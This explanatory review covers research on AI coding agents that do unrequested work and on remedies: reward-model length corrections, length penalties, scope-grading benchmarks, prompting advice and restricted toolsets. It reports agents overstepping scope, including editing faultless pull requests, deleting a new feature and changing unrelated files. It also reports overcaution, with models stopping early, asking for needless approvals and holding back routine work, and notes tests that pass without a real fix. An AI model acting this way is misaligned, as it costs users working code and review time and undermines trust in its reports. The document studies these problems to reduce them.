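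The study can't show how many rejections were due to unrequested work. One rejection category, breaking other code, covers patches that touch unrelated code and damage it. Another, poor code quality, includes verbosity but also any departure from the project's standards. METR had removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore testing requirements, so two common kinds of extras hardly counted. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could have responded to the maintainers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

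Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, looked for extras that reviewers had removed. They traced 12,343 functions that agents wrote in 1,664 merged pull requests (patches submitted for review). Developers deleted only 323 of the functions, or 2.6%, before merging. In the 397 pull requests that anyone revised, they deleted 9.9% of the functions.

These figures are a poor measure of excess. Developers may delete a useful function because the requirements changed, or keep a useless one because nobody noticed it. About three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, which could mean the code was good or the review was quick. The sample also leaves out all rejected pull requests.

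The study is better evidence of how hard it is to spot unneeded code. Watanabe and colleagues trained a program to predict deletions from features such as a function's length. It found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only 4.9% of the functions it flagged were deleted, so a reviewer would have to examine about 20 flagged functions to find one that would be deleted. GPT-4o found just 2.6% of the deleted functions. It predicted that one of them would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice. Code can be well written and still be unneeded, and a reviewer can't tell that from the code alone.

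Unneeded code can also introduce defects. Goel and colleagues checked the blocks of code that weren't needed to pass the benchmark's tests and found that 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. The agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs planted in needed code but only 31.2% of those planted in unneeded code.

An agent can damage work that was already finished. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models had to review and fix five pull requests that contained no faults. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. The instruction to fix the pull requests encouraged edits, so the test doesn't measure initiative alone, but a careful reviewer would have reported that nothing needed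 fixing.

Extras can also hide the requested change, as the renamed variables do in the validation example. Goel and colleagues cite research finding that "tangled" changes, which combine a fix with unrelated edits, make records of where bugs occurred less reliable. Someone must also maintain every extra that stays in the program, as with gold-plating in human projects. The studies of AI patches described here stop at or before the merge, so they don't measure this maintenance work.

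### Add it, offer it or leave it out

Whether an extra is worth adding depends on how likely the user is to want it and what it costs if they don't. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked this out for LookOut, a 1990s program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In Horvitz's equations, acting and doing nothing are equally good when that probability is:

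p* = loss if unwanted / (loss if unwanted + gain if wanted)

Above p*, the program should act. An invented example shows how the choice works for an AI assistant. An extra would save the user 20 minutes if they want it, which happens one time in five, and takes 6 minutes to read and check. The assistant could add it unasked, offer it in a sentence that takes 0.2 minutes to read, or leave it out, which gains and loses nothing. In minutes, the average results are:

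Adding it = 0.2 × 20 − 6 = −2

Offering it = 0.2 × (20 − 6) − 0.2 = 2.6

If the assistant adds the extra, the user spends 6 minutes on it every time, but if the assistant offers it first, the user spends that time only when they want the extra. Over 100 such occasions, adding it wastes 200 minutes, while offering it saves 260.

The extra wastes 6 minutes if unwanted and saves 14 if wanted, so adding it is better than leaving it out when the user is more than 30% likely to want it (p* = 6/20). Offering it is better still unless that chance is above about 97%, when the expected time wasted on an unwanted extra falls below the 0.2 minutes the offer takes to read. An offer is worth making if the chance is above about 1.4% (0.2/14).

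| Change to the example | Adding it (minutes) | Offering it (minutes) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2.6 | Offer it |
| The user wants it half the time | 4 | 6.8 | Offer it |
| The user wants it 98% of the time | 13.6 | 13.5 | Add it |
| It takes 0.1 minutes to read | 3.9 | 3.8 | Add it |
| The user wants it 1% of the time | −5.8 | −0.06 | Leave it out |
| The offer also costs 3 minutes in lost concentration | −2 | −0.4 | Leave it out |

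Extras that 98% of users want are mostly things the request already implies, such as updating an old test that checks for the wrong behaviour. The risk of defects counts against an extra in the same way as reading time. If the extra has a 5% chance of causing a bug that takes two hours to fix, that risk adds an average of 6 minutes. Adding the extra would then lose 8 minutes if it stayed in the program, while offering it would still gain 1.4 minutes.

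The example assumes that users can tell from one sentence whether they want something. In practice, some will turn down an extra they would have valued if they had seen it, so the example overstates the benefit of offering.

### When asking costs too much

Reading time adds up when an assistant makes many offers. Twenty offers, each with a 1% chance of being useful, take 4 minutes to read and save 2.8 minutes on average. In the original example, the gain disappears if the user accepts the offer and then has to wait 13 minutes for the result. An agent that stops halfway through a long task to ask about an optional extra could waste much more of its user's time, so such an offer is better placed in a note after the requested work is done.

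Questions about the task itself are different, because the agent may need the answers to do what the user asked, but asking more of them doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. A model trained to choose its questions matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The users were simulated, so the experiment couldn't measure how irritating the questions were. When a question isn't worth asking, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

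Two studies give a rough idea of how often people take up unrequested suggestions. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days while a code editor offered to improve their code. The developers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They opened 31% of those that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer compared these offers to advertising. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of 398 unrequested interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive.

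These rates are far above the 1.4% that the example requires, but users may open an offer without wanting what it contains. Only 27% of the developers in Kuo and colleagues' study rated the suggestions as reliable. Neither set of figures measures how many minutes the suggestions saved. Still, disruption alone probably wouldn't reverse the result. If 12% of offers each made the user lose 10 minutes of concentration, the average offer in the example would still save the user a net 1.4 minutes.

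### How people respond to help they didn't request

Unrequested help from colleagues often goes unthanked. *The benefits of receiving gratitude for helpers* (Lee, Bradburn and colleagues, 2019) compared help employees gave on request with help they gave unasked. One of its two studies collected 232 daily reports from 54 employees over ten days, according to the International Coaching Federation's *Unsolicited Help can have Toxic Effects in the Workplace*. Helpers were more likely to be thanked when someone had asked for the help. Those who were thanked felt they had made more of a difference and were more engaged in their work the next day.

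Russell Johnson, one of the researchers, thinks that people who help unasked often don't clearly understand the other person's problem. That could easily apply to a coding agent that tidies a file without knowing why someone wrote it that way. Johnson also said in MSUToday's *Keep to yourself, don't offer co-workers help unless asked* (2018) that recipients begin to doubt their own competence. But Lee and colleagues studied the effects on helpers, so his claim about recipients is an interpretation, and a lack of thanks doesn't prove that the help was useless.

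*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports an experiment in which 571 US workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI add-on. Some read that they had asked it for help, some that it had offered help and waited for an answer, and some that it had produced a draft unasked. The average score for feeling threatened was 2.47 when they had asked, 2.93 after an offer and 2.84 after an unrequested draft. The last two scores didn't differ significantly, so the experiment found no evidence that asking permission makes unrequested help less threatening.

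So an offer may have drawbacks beyond the time it takes to read. However, the effect was small, with the type of help explaining only about 2% of the variation in the scores. The participants were also imagining help with a task they were doing themselves. Someone who has delegated a fix to an agent may not take a note about a second copy of the rule as a comment on their ability, though the experiment didn't test this.

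Extra work also takes employees time and tires them, whereas an assistant produces it cheaply. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the average run on a faultless pull request cost between $0.06 and $0.73. At $60 an hour, 6 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $6, so most of the expense is the reviewer's time.

This difference changes whether an extra is worth offering, as well as who spends time on it. Suppose an employee would need 15 minutes to produce the extra in the example. Counting that time, adding it unasked would lose 17 minutes on average and offering it would lose 0.4, so the employee should do neither. If an assistant can produce the same extra in seconds, offering it gains 2.6 minutes on average. Faster production makes more extras worth offering, but a user who receives this one unasked still needs 6 minutes to read it.

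## What reduces unrequested work?

Preventing an unwanted extra is better than leaving the user to read and reject it. Developers can change what training rewards or how they test their models, and users can change their instructions or limit an agent's tools. Tests have shown benefits from several of these remedies, though they often measured length rather than unrequested work. Some remedies also make assistants leave out things that users want.

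### Correcting the reward model

If a reward model scores longer answers higher for no good reason, developers can try to remove the influence of length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this without retraining the reward model. For a set of school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a short correct answer (171 words on average), a short wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words).

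An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. None of the five models tested did so. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually ranked it first when it was padded. Several newer models instead gave padded answers lower scores. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected, since a short wrong answer could now outscore a long correct one.

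Fein and colleagues made their correction inside the reward model, on its activations, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score. They took the average activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave them a direction, p, that stands for length. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, of any new answer:

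corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the activations were only two numbers, (3, 4), and p were (1, 0), the corrected activations would be (0, 4). The first number, which tracked length, could no longer affect the score.

On a broad benchmark, the correction cut the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's scores from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% after). The correction also helped when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, which is closer to what happens in training. The average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the chosen answers were correct slightly more often (62.8%, up from 62.1%).

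Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce sycophancy, the reward models' preference for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, without drawbacks such as less agreement with right answers. Unrequested work may also be harder to correct than length. Padding looks much the same in any answer, but whether rewriting a class is excessive depends on the request. The researchers didn't test unrequested work, and they used the corrected scores to choose among finished answers, not to train an assistant.

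### Why a length penalty can remove the wrong things

A simpler remedy is to subtract points for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a model with 3 billion parameters:

Adjusted score = r(y) − λ × n / 100

r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, n is the number of tokens in y, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so training removes the text that adds least to the score per token, even though the user may need other text less.

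Suppose an assistant's note about the validation fix contains both a table that repeats the changes and a warning that nobody has tested the rule on foreign postcodes. With λ at 4 and the invented scores below, training would teach the assistant to keep the table and drop the warning.

| Part of the note | Tokens | Reward model's score | Penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table that repeats the changes | 60 | +3.0 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
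| Warning about foreign postcodes | 20 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. As Lamparth and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank by about 17%, from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of these problems appeared in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty almost certainly caused them.

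Confidence may have risen because expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models already tend to give them lower scores. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking the correct answer when it began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The assistant's loss of accuracy is harder to explain, though shorter answers may have omitted reasoning that helped it.

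This was one small model, and length penalties don't always do visible harm. Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, and it scored as well as versions that wrote much more. But their benchmark measured which answer was better overall, and a judge could easily miss a small increase in overconfidence.

Most research on these remedies doesn't check for such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference-based training, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had shifted the problem to another feature. They also retested an earlier method for correcting length bias. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it left four of the five reward models favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias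 than before. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall figure made the correction look much better than it was. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring how the corrected reward model changes an assistant's outputs, including at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.

A later stage of preference training that favours short answers can also help, as it did in Han's experiment. For code, developers can penalise unneeded edits instead of length, as Zhu and colleagues did with some success. But an edit penalty needs a reference fix, and any mistake in the reference becomes part of the reward. If the reference corrects only one copy of the validation rule, an agent that corrects both will lose points for the second.

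### Grading patches as a maintainer would

Developers are unlikely to fix a problem that their benchmarks don't measure, and METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

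Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to score anything at all. The others add points for qualities such as readability. One type of criterion checks scope in up to three ways:

- It can list the files that an agent may or may not change.
- It can limit the number of changed lines, the net growth of the program or the number of changed files.
- It can have a language model check that the changes stay in the right place, such as inside one function.

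For the validation fix, a maintainer might allow changes only to the rule and its tests, up to 30 lines. A patch that also rewrites a class would break that limit and fail. If the maintainer had made scope a blocker, the patch would score zero even if it passed every test. Lu and colleagues also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail. This catches extra tests that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything.

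A strict scope limit could reward an agent for doing too little. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a closely related place, Cognition expects the agent to fix both. This case is almost the same as the second copy of the validation rule on the checkout page.

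That is stricter than Anthropic's general advice to point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. The two can be compatible if a request covers a second instance of the same bug but not a different bug, though maintainers still have to decide what is in scope for each task. An agent trained to meet their criteria would learn their view of scope, which other users may not share.

When Cognition launched the new version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. The drop doesn't show that the model does too much, because the new version has not only more blocking criteria but also reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and a patch can fail for reasons unrelated to scope. For example, one task in the first version required an agent to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly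 used the function for only the first line of longer warnings and printed the rest directly. The program behaved correctly, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function might affect only part of a warning. To measure unrequested work, Cognition would need to report scope failures separately.

A benchmark could also score how much code an agent changes and how soon it stops. It would need both because, in the refactoring experiment described earlier, the model that stopped first didn't change the least code. An agent that never edited anything would get perfect marks for both, so the benchmark would have to mix finished programs with programs that still need work, so that it rewards agents for telling them apart.

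### What developers tell their users

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models, in published principles, to stay within a request. Advice to users gives a better idea of where models fall short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. For users who see this, it offers a sample instruction that tells the model not to clean up the code around a bug fix, add comments to code it hasn't changed, or handle errors that can't occur.

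Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned that models may create new files for testing, and the current guide suggests telling them to delete these files when they finish. An unofficial guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, warns that the model occasionally acts when the user wanted only analysis, for instance by drafting an unrequested email.

Anthropic also advises users to ask explicitly for anything they want beyond what a task strictly requires. In its example, "Create an analytics dashboard" becomes a request that also asks for as many relevant features as possible. Users may even have to say that they want changes made, because a model asked to "suggest some changes" will sometimes only suggest them.

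The advice for a newer model is mostly about doing too little. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes ends a long task early with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, especially at its lower effort settings. It may also report nearby problems without fixing them, ask for approvals it doesn't need or hold back routine work. Users should often want a nearby problem reported rather than fixed, as the earlier example of offering an extra showed, but they don't benefit when the model stops before finishing the work they requested.

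This change makes it risky to keep old instructions. An instruction to do only the minimum might restrain Opus 4.6 but make Fable 5.2 stop even sooner. Anthropic recommends reviewing instructions written for earlier models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for more advanced models.

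These guides record Anthropic's experience with its products. They show that the developer of a widely used agent considers overengineering a real problem, and that the balance between doing too much and too little can shift from one model to the next. They don't give rates for these behaviours or attribute them to a particular stage of training, so they aren't evidence that raters' preferences caused the extra work.

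### Clear requests and approved plans

Users can state the scope in their request. *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) recommends telling the model what "done" looks like and when to stop and ask. For the validation fix, a user could write: "Correct the postcode rule wherever it appears and update its tests. Change nothing else, but list any other problems in a note." This allows the second correction and rules out the rewritten class, but still lets the model make useful suggestions.

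Statements like this can help considerably, as they did in Qu and colleagues' hand-picked scenarios, but the user has to know enough about the program to set the right limit. Someone who had never seen the checkout page might write "change only this file" and prevent the fix that customers need.

A plan can help when the user doesn't know the program well. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes a workflow in which Claude Code explores the program and plans the change before editing anything. If the plan includes "rewrite the discount class", the user can remove that step before the code is written. Boehm's advice to remove requirements that are hard to justify works the same way.

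No one seems to have measured how much reviewing a plan first reduces unrequested work, but a rough calculation suggests that it isn't worth doing for every small fix. Suppose a plan takes one minute to read and lets the user avoid an unrequested change that would take six minutes to review. If unrequested changes occur in 6.62% of sessions, as at Meta, reading the plan takes one minute and saves an average of 0.4 minutes. The user would break even if one task in six contained such a change. Plans are more valuable for long tasks, where they can also reveal a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours on the wrong thing.

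### Tools that limit what an agent can change

An agent with a tool that can rewrite any file may change more than it needs to. Do and colleagues tried to prevent this with CODE-KIT, which combines written rules with five specialized tools. Two of the tools help an agent trace which parts of a program depend on one another. The other three extract a piece of code, modify it in place or remove a function safely. A separate language model reads each request and gives the agent only the rules and tools the task needs. For example, if the task is to write one function, the agent gets a tool that can edit only that function.

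With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT cut the average rate of misbehaviour from 12.77% to 6.11% in the smolagents harness (a 52% reduction) and from 18.19% to 12.31% in OpenHands (32%). These averages cover all eleven kinds of misbehaviour in the benchmark. About half of the improvement in each harness came from agents reading the right files and completing more tasks, which has little to do with extra work. The table separates the measures closest to unrequested work from the share of tasks agents failed to complete.

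| Harness and remedy | Changed the user's code or description | Left unrequested files | Edited unrelated files | Failed to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, no remedy | 11.94% | 6.67% | 5.33% | 32.11% |
| smolagents, written rules | 11.72% | 7.56% | 4.83% | 44.00% |
| smolagents, all five tools | 4.67% | 2.33% | 0.83% | 52.61% |
| smolagents, CODE-KIT | 0.33% | 0.33% | 1.67% | 23.89% |
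| OpenHands, no remedy | 16.89% | 6.44% | 15.22% | 40.06% |
| OpenHands, written rules | 18.56% | 7.17% | 10.67% | 46.90% |
| OpenHands, all five tools | 9.61% | 8.06% | 11.78% | 38.83% |
| OpenHands, CODE-KIT | 10.66% | 2.17% | 10.11% | 24.78% |

In smolagents, CODE-KIT almost eliminated unrequested files and unintended changes to the user's text. In OpenHands, it reduced unrequested files by about two-thirds, but the other two kinds of extra work by only about a third. Agents in OpenHands could still bypass the special tools by using the harness's own file editor and shell commands.

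Written rules alone did little to reduce extra work and made failures more common in both harnesses. This is the clearest sign in these results that telling an agent to be careful can make it do too little. The exact failure rates are uncertain because the language model's judgments of completion matched people's on only 72% of a sample. Do and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough, but their rules were general advice, such as inspecting the relevant files first. The scope statements that worked for Qu and colleagues specified what the user had agreed to in that task.

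Giving agents all five tools at once also raised failures in smolagents to more than half of tasks, which Do and colleagues attribute to agents sometimes picking the wrong tool. Failures fell below their original level in both harnesses when CODE-KIT chose the tools for each task. Progent, an existing system that enforces hard limits on what an agent may do, also reduced failures slightly in smolagents (to 29.03%) and more in OpenHands (to 30.14%). Restricting an agent therefore doesn't have to make it less useful, as long as the restrictions fit the task.

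The gains may be smaller with other models or broader tasks. With Qwen3-Coder, CODE-KIT reduced average misbehaviour by 12% in smolagents and 32.3% in OpenHands. The benchmark's tasks were also narrow, such as writing one function or moving it to another file, so the right tools were fairly easy to choose in advance. When an agent builds a new feature, the files it needs may not be clear until it has started, and Do and colleagues expect such work to need tools that set limits across many steps.
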